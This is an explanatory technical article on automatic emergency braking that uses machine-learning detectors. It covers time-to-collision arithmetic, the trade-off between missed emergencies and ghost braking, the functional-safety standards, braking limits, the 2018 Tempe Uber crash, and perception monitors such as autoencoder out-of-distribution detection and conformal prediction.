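# Safety measures for automatic emergency braking that relies on machine learning

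## How emergency braking with machine learning works, and the two ways it fails

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent, or adds force when the driver has braked too gently. Most current systems monitor the road with radar and a camera, and a few newer ones use lidar (ranging by laser) or thermal sensors, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), a proposal by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to require AEB on new light vehicles. In 2019, police in the United States recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, which killed 1,798 people, and 6,272 pedestrians died in motor vehicle crashes. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety which found that AEB cut rear-end crashes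 by 50% and daylight pedestrian crashes by 27%.

Emergency braking needs machine learning mainly to interpret camera images. Fairly simple physics gives distance and speed from a radar echo, but nobody has managed to write rules that identify pedestrians in an image in every coat, posture and light. Engineers instead train a neural network on labelled pictures until it detects pedestrians, vehicles and other objects reliably enough to be useful. This network, called the detector, is usually right, but its errors are hard to predict, and its output can lead to full braking within a second.

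### From sensor data to the brakes

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking (the ego car) is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a country road when a pedestrian walks into its lane 80 m ahead. The car's radar measures how far away each object is and how fast the gap is closing, while its camera delivers ten or more images a second. The detector takes each image and returns boxes around supposed objects, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Software then combines the camera's boxes with the radar's echoes (fusion) and links detections over time into a track, which gives the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis* (Sini and Violante, 2020) describes the general layout of driver assistance in much the same order: sensors, fusion, a logic stage that picks the response,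 and actuators, here the brakes.

A break in tracking can cause a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway driving in which the perception system lost the car ahead for more than 0.4 s. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

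The logic stage needs a measure of urgency. The usual one is time to collision (TTC), the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

TTC = d / v

For the pedestrian at 80 m, with the car closing at 20 m/s, TTC is 4 s. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) use the same threshold in SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system they built to run in a simulator and describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. When the radar shows that an object's TTC has fallen below 4 s, the software passes the latest camera image to the detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second learned model compares the image with the training data, and a set of simple rules rejects implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK sends the brake command only if the detection passes both checks.

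A car at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At constant speed it would cover that distance in a time of v/(2a), so to avoid hitting a stationary object it must start braking while TTC is at least v/(2a). The car must therefore brake earlier when it is moving faster or has less grip. At 20 m/s, with 9 m/s² of braking (hard braking on a dry road), it needs about 22 m and must start braking at a TTC of at least 1.1 s. If the road or the system allows only 5 m/s², it needs 40 m and must start at 2 s. If the object is moving away at a steady speed, v is the closing speed.

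Between 4 s and 1.1 s, the car has almost three seconds to gather more evidence and alert the driver. Bosch's *The automatic emergency braking protects against rear-end collisions* describes one supplier's sequence for speeds above 30 km/h. The system prepares the brakes, warns the driver by sound or light, and then gives a short, noticeable jerk of the brakes. Next, it brakes partially to reduce speed and give the driver more time. If the driver presses the brake pedal, the system adds any further braking needed.

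Near the end of that window, even a short delay can cause a high-speed collision. If braking starts a time t after the last moment at which the car could still stop fully, the car hits the object at a speed of √(2avt). In the example, a delay of 0.4 s means the car hits the object at √144 = 12 m/s (43 km/h) instead of stopping in time.

### Which parts learn

Most designs use machine learning only for perception, and hand-written rules based on TTC or distance turn the detector's output into a braking decision. These rules are easy to inspect but can be unreliable when the tracks they use are noisy, so some developers have trained the decision as well. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) examines an AEB design whose braking policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation, receives rewards and penalties, and is trained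 to favour the actions that bring the most reward. With this approach, some of the danger arises during development, because a designer who leaves a goal out of the reward function can produce a policy that brakes wrongly even when every part of the car works.

Some cars on the road also use machine learning to decide when to brake. Wang and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto trained a network that takes the recent positions, speeds and accelerations of the car and everything around it and outputs the probability that the car should brake now. Li Auto installed it by remote update in hundreds of thousands of cars. Over more than a billion kilometres, the distance driven per accident was 35% higher than with the company's purely rule-based system. The other steps in the chain are the same as before, and a mistake at any step causes one of two braking failures.

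### Missed emergencies and ghost braking

A missed emergency is an imminent collision for which the system brakes too late, too weakly or not at all. Ghost braking, which the press calls phantom braking, is emergency braking when no collision is imminent. Brakes can fail in both ways without machine learning. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) lists insufficient deceleration and unintended deceleration as separate hazards of ordinary brakes. The hazard analysis that Qi and colleagues use distinguishes four kinds of unsafe command: absent when needed, present when harmful, badly timed, and wrong in duration. Braking that stops too soon contributes to a missed emergency, while braking that continues after the danger has passed causes the same kind of harm as ghost braking.

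Reducing one of the two failures increases the other. A detector scores each possible object, and engineers choose the threshold above which a detection counts. If they lower the threshold, the system picks up more faint or half-hidden pedestrians, but also more shadows, signs and parked cars. Raising it removes these false alarms but makes the system miss some pedestrians. Waiting for more images before braking has the same effect as a higher threshold, and increases the impact speed by the amount calculated above.

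A camera-based braking rule built for a driving-simulation contest shows how many false alarms a sensitive setting can cause. In its initial, sensitive setting, the rule in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) triggered at least 1 s before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions. It also triggered in 29 of 46 runs where nothing was wrong. Most of those false alarms came from cars parked along the kerb. Seen at an angle, the box around a parked car is wider than the car's footprint on the road, and its corner extended into the planned path. The contest's scoring did not penalise a car for being hit from behind, so a cautious rule could score well there and be dangerous on a real road. The test also replayed recorded runs in which braking could not change the outcome, so it is unknown how many of the 38 crashes the rule would have prevented.

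Wang and colleagues measured the same trade-off between avoiding crashes and avoiding needless slowing across several ways of training a braking trigger. They used 2,000 simulated accident scenes and 6,000 safe but misleading ones. The collision score is 100 if the car avoided every crash, with partial credit for crashes at reduced speed. The comfort score is 100 if the car never slowed without cause.

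| Braking trigger | Collision score | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 47.51 | 96.23 |
| Trained on labelled events only | 47.90 | 92.70 |
| Self-training on unlabelled driving | 58.77 | 89.23 |
| Noisy Student (a variant of self-training) | 62.39 | 85.73 |
| Meta-feedback training, unmodified | 62.43 | 81.72 |
| Wang and colleagues' full method | 67.80 | 97.67 |

In the first five rows, every improvement in collision avoidance reduces comfort, but the last row breaks this pattern. In self-training and related methods, one network labels raw driving data to train another, so the first network's mistakes spread to the second. The full method discards confident "brake" labels where TTC exceeds 10 s, since these are clearly not emergencies, and removes ambiguous human labels from the reference set. The trade-off therefore applies when only adjusting a given model's threshold,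 while better training or better information can improve both collision avoidance and comfort. Someone must still set a threshold and choose which error to prefer.

That choice depends heavily on how rare emergencies are. A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million decisions would still cause a ghost braking about every 28 hours of driving. For most drivers, real emergencies are far rarer than that. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, distinguishes between warning and intervening. An occasional needless warning does little harm as long as drivers still trust the system, but needless hard braking can cause a crash when other traffic is following. Designers of systems that intervene will therefore tend not to have them brake in doubtful cases.

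### Severity, exposure and controllability

The car industry compares such hazards using ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which rates each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the probability of being in a situation where the hazard matters, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability has four classes, from controllable in general to difficult or impossible to control. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that this means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics. A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, and higher levels require more rigorous development. Hazards that need no special safety measures fall into a class below A, called QM.

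Becker and colleagues, who worked through 201 driving situations and kept the worst rating for each hazard, note that even a hazard of the highest severity may be rated only A or QM if the situation is rare or the driver can control it. Borg's team rated SMIRK's missed pedestrians as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, but rated its ghost braking as barely controllable. A missed emergency also leaves the car no worse than one without AEB, as long as the driver has not come to rely on the system, while hard braking on an empty road creates a new danger.

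The evidence supports the pessimism about ghost braking. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, put 32 people in a driving simulator with partial automation switched on. According to the journal version of the study, the car mistook a turning vehicle for an obstacle in its path and braked at 5 m/s² with a truck behind it. Drivers could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator, which goes against normal driving habits in an emergency stop. Twenty-five of the 32 failed to do so, although half of the group had received written instructions. The drivers were fairly young and undistracted, and the experimenters had them pass the truck beforehand so that they would know it was there.

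The optimism about missed emergencies is less well founded. Paula and colleagues infer from earlier research that drivers need 0.8 to 1.3 s to start braking in an urgent and surprising event. With the 1.1 s from the worked example added, the pedestrian must be visible, and the driver looking, about 1.9 to 2.4 s before impact. In one experiment they review, drivers reacted 1.0 to 1.5 s more slowly when partial automation was on and failed to respond to a braking car ahead. Rating controllability as high therefore assumes an attentive driver, and that assumption becomes less reliable the more smoothly the car drives itself. If there is no active driver, the standard sets controllability at C3, the worst class, according to the engineering publication EE World Online.

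Sini and Violante propose making these ratings less subjective by simulating the failure. They base severity on the speed difference at impact and controllability on the TTC left when danger begins. They tested the method on an AEB system by switching the function off and measuring the result. They did not test unintended braking, which is an unfortunate omission because a driver's intuition is least reliable for that hazard.

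### Faults, and systems that work as built

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which something breaks or the software departs from its specification. In its *Risk Assessment*, the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source self-driving software, gives the example of unintended braking caused by a software bug. Engineers can find and fix such a bug, then show that the program meets its specification.

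Much of what goes wrong with a learned detector happens while every component works as designed. In the contest entry with the parked cars, the program ran exactly as written, yet the car braked for nothing because a flat box poorly represents the space a car occupies. This kind of flaw is called a functional insufficiency and falls under ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), which covers harm from a system that works as built but perceives or performs too poorly. Under SOTIF, engineers look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual posture, and change the function or limit its use where the remaining risk is too high. They test the dangerous situations they know about and then search for unknown ones. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks. The hardest problem in practice is that no amount of searching shows how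 many unknown situations remain.

Neither standard gives much detail on training data or neural networks. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, fills part of this gap. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI components and SOTIF to cover their insufficiencies. It also adds a causal model of how AI errors arise, a method for deriving a model's safety requirements, and guidance on managing data, testing, and supervision after the car is on the road. It sets no figure for acceptable accuracy because, according to its introduction, applications vary too much and the technology moves too fast for detailed requirements that would fit every product. Developers must instead put together a safety case for their own system, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO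 already lists the document as due for revision.

### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

A high detection score is not enough on its own, partly because errors of the same kind can differ enormously in how they affect the car. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyzes errors from a recorded street scene. A detector missed a car ahead for 38 frames, which would have called for braking at 10 m/s², the top of the scale, although a gentle lane change would also have avoided the car. A non-existent object elsewhere in the scene called for no more than 1.46 m/s² of braking at any moment, but it persisted for 24 frames, and the needless loss of speed added up to 17.5 m/s. An accuracy score doesn't measure these differences because it only counts wrong frames.

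Errors also come in runs, because a pedestrian whose dark coat blends into a hedge in one image wears the same coat in the next. If misses were independent, a detector that misses 7% of pedestrians in single images would miss five times in a row less than twice in a million tries. Because they are not, a detector with a respectable average can still miss a few people all the way to impact. The average also depends on the test images. The network that Wang's team trained only on labelled events, a set rich in hazards, braked needlessly more often than the hand-written rules in safe scenes.

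The detector is only one part of the braking system. A false detection of a pedestrian far off the road harms nobody, while a correct detection that arrives half a second late may be useless. Borg and colleagues cite earlier work that says accuracy metrics alone cannot establish safety and that many violations appear only when the model runs inside a complete system. They therefore tested SMIRK by letting it brake a simulated car, in addition to scoring its detector on stored images.

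### The measures around the detector

Engineers cannot make the detector perfect, so they add other safeguards. Some of these restrict braking. They may allow it only within a certain speed range or below a certain TTC, limit its force and duration, or let the driver cancel it. These limits reduce ghost braking, but each can cause a missed emergency if engineers set it too tightly.

Other measures monitor perception. A monitor runs alongside the detector and judges whether its current output can be trusted. The output may be unreliable because, for example, the image is unlike anything in the training data. A cross-check compares the camera's output with the radar's or with simple physical rules. If the output can't be trusted, the system must switch to a reduced mode, warn the driver or hand over to a separate system that can brake on its own. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking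 Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) proposes such a separate system, a redundant last-resort brake for sudden intrusions that the main system cannot process in time.

The remaining measures apply after cars are sold. Manufacturers collect data from cars in use, regulators investigate complaints, and recalls or remote updates change the cars' software.

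## When the car may brake, how hard and for how long

The simplest safeguards for a learned detector limit how hard, for how long and at what speeds the system may brake, and when it may override the driver. These limits are ordinary code, so engineers can inspect and test them without knowing why the detector makes mistakes.

Two cases at 20 m/s (72 km/h) show the benefits and drawbacks of each limit. In the first, the detector reports a real pedestrian 30 m ahead. In the second, it reports a pedestrian who does not exist while another car follows 20 m behind. Braking at 9 m/s² stops the car in 22.2 m, so in the first case it has 7.8 m to spare, or 0.39 s at its initial speed. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below assume that the brakes reach the commanded force instantly, which makes every policy look slightly better than it is.

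### Waiting until the driver can no longer steer away

A system that brakes at a time to collision (TTC) of 3 s will often brake for something the driver was about to avoid. In *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, Seiniger (2021), of Germany's federal highway research institute, points out that the system cannot reliably know the driver's intentions and usually does not know the whole scene. A driver closing in on a parked van may be planning to pull out around it. Once it is too late to swerve, braking cannot interrupt a better manoeuvre. Seiniger puts this point at about 1 s before impact for cars and 2 s for trucks.

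The time needed to swerve is about the same at any speed, but the time needed to brake, v/(2a), grows with speed. At a deceleration of 9 m/s², both are 1 s at 18 m/s (65 km/h). Below that speed, a car can wait until TTC is 1 s and still stop before impact. A car that waits that long hits a stationary object at 6.3 m/s if it was travelling at 20 m/s, and at 19 m/s if it was travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A late threshold therefore prevents needless braking when the driver is in control, but leaves fast cars too little time to stop. It also does little to prevent braking for a false detection that first appears close to the car.

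Regulators have also limited how early emergency braking may start. UNECE's *Regulation No 131* (2014), the United Nations rule for trucks and buses, did not allow it to start in the regulation's tests until the time to collision (TTC) had fallen to 3 s. The regulation defined emergency braking as a demand for deceleration of at least 4 m/s².

### Waiting for more images

Some false detections last for only one or two images, such as a reflection or a passing shadow. Engineers can filter these out by requiring the detector to report the pedestrian in several images in a row. At ten images a second, waiting for three more takes 0.3 s. The car in the example covers 6 m in that time, then uses 22.2 m of the remaining 24 m and stops 1.8 m short of the pedestrian. Waiting for five more images takes 0.5 s and 10 m. The car then hits the pedestrian at

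√(20² − 2 × 9 × 20) = √40 ≈ 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

Waiting for two extra images therefore causes a collision where the car would otherwise have stopped in time. The same delay would do no harm if the detector had first reported the pedestrian at 60 m, because the car would then have 1.9 s to spare. Confirmation is mainly harmful when someone appears suddenly at close range, for instance from between parked cars, which is also when the driver is least likely to react in time.

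Confirming a detection across several images removes brief errors but not persistent ones. A parked car that wrongly seems to stick out into the lane does so in every image, so the system will still brake for it, a few tenths of a second later.

### Warning first, then braking gently

Like Bosch's system, most carmakers' systems warn the driver before braking hard. Honda's *Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)* describes three stages: an alert, an alert with light braking, and forceful braking once the system determines that a collision is unavoidable. The 2025 Nissan Leaf combines the first warning with partial braking, repeats both if the driver does nothing, and brakes harder when a collision becomes imminent. Toyota's *PCS (Pre-Collision System)* mentions moderate braking with the warning only when the object is a vehicle.

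Light braking, like a warning, does little harm if it turns out to be needless, and it gives the driver a chance to intervene. The danger is that a fixed sequence of stages uses up time. The pedestrian in the example is only 1.5 s away, which leaves no time for a long warning. Honda therefore allows its system to skip stages.

Regulators have gradually given up some of this caution for trucks. The 2014 text of UNECE's regulation required a warning before emergency braking and limited the speed a vehicle could lose during the warning to 15 km/h or 30% of the total reduction, whichever was higher. For a truck stopping from 80 km/h, the limit was 24 km/h. A supplement in force since September 2023 allows more slowing during the warning, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131*. IGARR's *Draft change to the UN Regulation No. 131* (2022) describes a separate revision that calls for much stronger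 braking for stationary objects, even without a warning.

Partial braking is most useful while the system is still confirming a detection, rather than afterward. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² during the 0.5 s in which it waits for more images, and at 9 m/s² from then on, it begins full braking at 18.5 m/s, 20.4 m from the pedestrian. It needs 19 m to stop, so it stops 1.4 m short. Without braking during the same 0.5 s, the car hit the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s. If the detection disappears during the wait, the car has slowed by at most 1.5 m/s.

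### Limits on force, duration and total speed reduction

These limits mainly protect people in the cars behind. Suppose the ego car brakes to a full stop for a pedestrian who does not exist, and the driver 20 m behind needs 1.5 s to react. The car behind travels 30 m before its driver brakes, so it needs 52.2 m to stop but has only 42.2 m. Even if it brakes as hard as the ego car, it hits the ego car at about 13.4 m/s (48 km/h).

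If the false braking lasts only 0.5 s, the ego car loses 4.5 m/s and carries on at 15.5 m/s. The driver behind brakes in the same way 1.5 s later, so the gap shrinks by 4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 m and about 13 m remains. In general, when both cars brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the reaction time. With a gap of 20 m and a reaction time of 1.5 s, the cars do not touch as long as the false braking removes less than 13.3 m/s (48 km/h).

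An older Tesla manual for the Model 3 describes a limit close to that figure. When travelling at 56 km/h or faster, the car released the brakes after slowing by 50 km/h, so a car travelling at 90 km/h slowed to 40 km/h and the driver had to do any further braking. With this limit, the car in the pedestrian example would slow from 72 to 22 km/h (6.1 m/s) and hit the pedestrian at that speed if the driver did nothing. This is a bad result because the car could have stopped, but the braking still removes 91% of its kinetic energy. Tesla's later manual page for the Model Y, *Collision Avoidance Assist*, gives no fixed figure and says the reduction depends on driving speed and surroundings.

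Volvo's *Speed reduction option with assistance at risk of collision* lists maximum speed reductions of 60 km/h for a vehicle ahead, 50 km/h for a cyclist and 45 km/h for a pedestrian. Volvo presents these figures as what the system can achieve and does not explain how far they result from the limits of the sensors, the limits of the brakes or a deliberate restriction.

A cap on braking force that looks moderate can give up half of the reduction in impact speed. If the car brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² with no delay, it hits the pedestrian 30 m ahead at √(400 − 300) = 10 m/s. It would need 6.7 m/s² to stop in time, so the last 1.7 m/s² of braking reduces the impact speed as much as the first 5 m/s². The cap does allow the driver behind to avoid a crash even if false braking continues to a standstill, but only by braking harder than the ego car. The car behind stays at least 7 m away if it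 brakes at 9 m/s², but still hits the ego car if it brakes at 5 m/s².

The table compares the two cases. In the second, the driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and can brake at 9 m/s².

| Braking policy | Real pedestrian 30 m ahead | False detection, car 20 m behind |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² at once, until stopped | Stops 7.8 m short | Rear-end crash at 13.4 m/s |
| 9 m/s² after 0.3 s | Stops 1.8 m short | Same crash, unless the detection disappears first |
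| 9 m/s² after 0.5 s | Hits at 6.3 m/s | Same crash, unless the detection disappears first |
| 5 m/s² at once, until stopped | Hits at 10 m/s | No crash; gap shrinks to 7 m |
| 9 m/s² at once, released after losing 50 km/h | Hits at 6.1 m/s | Rear-end crash at about 4 m/s |
| 9 m/s² for 0.5 s, then released | Hits at 15.5 m/s | No crash; 13 m left |
| 3 m/s² for 0.5 s, then 9 m/s² if the detection persists | Stops 1.4 m short | No crash and about 18 m left if the detection disappears; otherwise a rear-end crash |

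Short braking pulses protect the driver behind well but do almost nothing for the pedestrian, unless they prompt the ego car's own driver to brake. Of the policies that stop for the pedestrian, only the last slows the car during the wait, and it protects the driver behind from false detections only if they disappear quickly.

Carmakers also limit what the system does after the main braking. The Leaf releases its brakes about 2 s after stopping, and Kia's *Stopping vehicle and ending brake control* gives the same figure. This keeps a car that stopped by mistake from blocking the lane for long, but if the car stopped for a real pedestrian, a driver who is still confused after 2 s may let it roll towards them. The Hongqi HS7 blocks new automatic braking for 20 s after the last warning, which prevents a series of false stops but leaves the car without automatic braking if a second emergency occurs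 in that time.

Another common rule ends braking when the system no longer detects anything ahead. Nissan, Tesla and Honda all use some version of it. The rule shortens unnecessary braking when a false detection disappears, but it can also release the brakes during an emergency if the detector briefly loses a real pedestrian.

### Limits on speed

Many systems brake for pedestrians only within a certain speed range. Nissan gives a range of 10 to 80 km/h, and Toyota gives about 5 to 80 km/h, though its system brakes for vehicles ahead at up to 180 km/h. An upper limit for pedestrians makes some sense because they are rare on fast roads, so a larger share of pedestrian detections there will be false, and needless hard braking is more dangerous at motorway speed.

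But an upper speed limit on automatic braking removes all of the benefit above that speed. If a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) starts braking at 9 m/s² when it is 25 m from a pedestrian, or 1 s away at that speed, it hits the pedestrian at about 13 m/s. With an upper limit of 80 km/h, the system would not brake, and the car would hit the pedestrian at 25 m/s. NHTSA proposed requiring AEB at any speed above 10 km/h because braking can make a fast crash less severe even when it cannot prevent it. The agency noted that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above 40 km/h, beyond the speeds that carmakers' earlier voluntary commitment covered.

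Tesla has widened the range of speeds at which its automatic emergency braking works. The upper limit in its manual rose from about 150 to 200 km/h in 2023, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla's Automatic Emergency Braking now works in reverse and at higher speeds* (2023).

### Letting the driver overrule the car

Drivers can usually cancel automatic braking by steering sharply or pressing the accelerator. The rules for trucks have long required something similar. UNECE's 2014 text let drivers interrupt the braking with any deliberate action that showed they were aware of the emergency. Ford warns drivers in its F-Max truck manual that the system may brake when the traffic situation is not critical, and tells them to be ready to suppress it. They can do this by pressing the accelerator far enough to press the button at the end of its travel, or by switching the system off.

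Carmakers differ on how the driver must press the accelerator to cancel automatic braking. In the Leaf, any press ends the braking. Honda's system stops braking only if the driver presses the pedal fully. According to Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual*, pedal pressure must rise from below 90% to above 90% during the braking, so holding down a pedal that was already fully pressed does not cancel it.

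An easy override lets drivers end false braking, but it also lets them cancel real braking by accident. Someone who sees a pedestrian at the last moment may wrench the wheel or hit the wrong pedal, and the software can easily treat either as an informed decision to override. A stiff override avoids this problem but may be too hard to use in time. Most drivers in the simulator study by Paula and colleagues failed to cancel false braking. The driver's ability to override is therefore a weak reason to give a system more braking authority, particularly when the driver has about a second to work out what is happening.

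### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 20 m/s while a human operator supervised. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes Uber's restrictions on emergency braking in detail. The car's automated driving system was experimental, not a production AEB, but its designers had to make the same trade-off.

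Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², although the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. It also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software didn't alert her that it had begun.

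Uber's reason was that false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. The concern had some basis, because in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. However, the NTSB does not attribute these crashes to needless braking.

After one second without braking, the software braked up to its limits only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. If avoiding a collision already requires braking at more than 7 m/s², it requires even harder braking a second later. In a real emergency, the car would therefore only slow gradually unless the pedestrian moved clear or the car found a way around her.

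The jerk limit was more restrictive than the cap on force. In the 30 m example, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² from the start stops in 28.6 m. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the car takes 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s². It has covered almost 26 m by then, and it hits the pedestrian at about 13 m/s. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would reduce that impact speed to about 5 m/s.

In Tempe, the radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her previous positions each time the label changed, so it could not predict that she was crossing the road. It recognised the danger only 1.2 s before impact, when the car was about 22 m away, judging by its recorded speeds. The software then suppressed braking for one second, the alert came 0.2 s before impact, and the car hit her at about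 39 mph (17 m/s). Braking at the permitted 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the danger would have cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s, and braking at 9 m/s² might just have stopped the car before it hit her.

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's distraction by video she was streaming on her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing a response may be reasonable in a system still in development, but concluded that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

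The Volvo also had its own AEB, which shut off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its AEB on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's path and speed. The AEB braked 1.4 s before impact. In 17 variations the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (4.5 m/s).

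These results are probably optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and the three collisions imply a speed reduction of more than 30 mph, while the NTSB says this AEB could reduce speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian. A track test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom provides stronger support. In that test, a standard XC90 approached a dummy pushing a bicycle and either avoided it or slowed significantly before impact.

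Uber later removed the suppression period, let the car brake hard to reduce the impact when a crash was unavoidable, and kept Volvo's AEB active after changing the frequency of its own radars. It reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this result is weak evidence about ghost braking at the speed of the Tempe crash. Uber also improved the perception software, and in its simulation the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 s before impact and stopped the car. With that much warning, limiting the car to gentler braking would have done far less harm.

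### When a limit is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when hard braking is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, B the harm that braking prevents if it is real, and C the harm that braking causes if it is not. Braking reduces the expected harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C).

If B is ten times C, the car should brake hard once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. C is high when another car follows closely and near zero on an empty road, so a fixed cap on braking designed for heavy traffic is needlessly strict when nobody is behind. A car with rear-facing sensors could relax the cap then.

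Uncertainty about a hazard justifies limiting automatic braking while the system is gathering better evidence or while an attentive driver still has time to act. Once the system has that evidence, uncertainty no longer justifies the limit. In the Tempe crash, the software still prevented hard braking after a full second of checking, even though the hazard remained, the operator had not responded, and the limit no longer protected anyone.

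The same reasoning supports scaling the braking to the system's confidence. Light braking does so little harm when the detection is false that it makes sense even at a low p, and it leaves more time to gather evidence. In the example, braking at 3 m/s² during confirmation let the car stop instead of colliding. Scaling can also make false braking easier for drivers to handle, because many false detections will disappear before the system brakes at full force.

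However, this argument requires the detector's confidence score to behave like a probability, and it may not. The score can be high for a shadow and low for a person in an unusual posture or carrying something large. Toyota and Honda both list a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, as the Tempe victim was, among the cases their systems may fail to detect. Braking in proportion to confidence would be weakest for the people the detector recognises least well. The score can also fluctuate from one image to the next, which would make the braking surge and fade, and engineers would have to test each additional braking level. SMIRK avoids these problems by always braking fully.

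The production systems described here mostly scale braking force with urgency instead. Honda's and Nissan's systems brake harder as a collision becomes more likely or closer, which they can judge largely from distance and closing speed. Combined with light braking while a detection is being confirmed, this approach gives most of the benefit of scaling without relying on the detector to identify its own errors. It still doesn't help when a false detection persists or when the detector never reports a pedestrian.

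## Monitors that judge whether the detector can be trusted

Limits on braking apply equally to right and wrong detections, whereas a monitor is meant to tell them apart. It uses the camera image, the detector's output or other information about the drive to score how far the detector can be trusted at that moment, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The braking software can then ignore a detection (a veto), brake as a precaution or warn the driver.

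Most monitors for driving are one of four kinds, two of which have easily confused names. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector looks for images unlike the model's training data. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the car is still within the road, speed, weather and light conditions that engineers designed the system for.

| Monitor | Receives | Computes | Raises an alarm when |
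|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detector | Camera image | Difference from the training images | The difference is too large |
| Uncertainty estimate | The detector's scores, often from several runs | How weak or inconsistent the scores are | The uncertainty is too high |
| ODD monitor | Weather, light, road type, image quality | Whether each condition is a permitted one | A condition falls outside the list |
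| Violation forecaster | The last few seconds of output, plus driving conditions | Likely values of a safety measure over the next few seconds | A pessimistic forecast breaks the limit |

### Comparing an image with the training data

A common OOD detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on the same sort of images as the detector. The list is too short to record every detail, so the network becomes good at rebuilding only the kinds of scene on which it trained. The monitor compares the original with the rebuilt image, pixel by pixel, and averages the squared differences:

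error = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here N is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the value of pixel i and x̂ᵢ is its rebuilt value. An error above the threshold marks the image as unfamiliar. SMIRK's second learned model works this way. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) describes an experiment in which the error distinguished foggy from clear scenes on a computer-generated highway.

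Fog is easy to detect because it changes almost every pixel. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall fills about 0.2% of an 800-by-600-pixel image, so even a very unusual pedestrian barely changes the average reconstruction error. An autoencoder that scores the whole image is therefore better at detecting bad weather or a dirty lens than a person in an odd posture.

### Giving the threshold a meaning

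An error of 0.03 means little by itself. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such a score into a false-alarm rate. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied it to a simulated braking system in which one network estimated the distance to the nearest obstacle and another controlled the brakes. Their method keeps some ordinary images out of the monitor's training (the calibration set) and scores each of them in advance. For a new image, the monitor then calculates a p-value:

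p = (calibration images that score at least as high) / (all calibration images)

If 12 of 1,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.012. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.01 will raise a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary images, however good or bad the scoring method is. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every 10 s on average.

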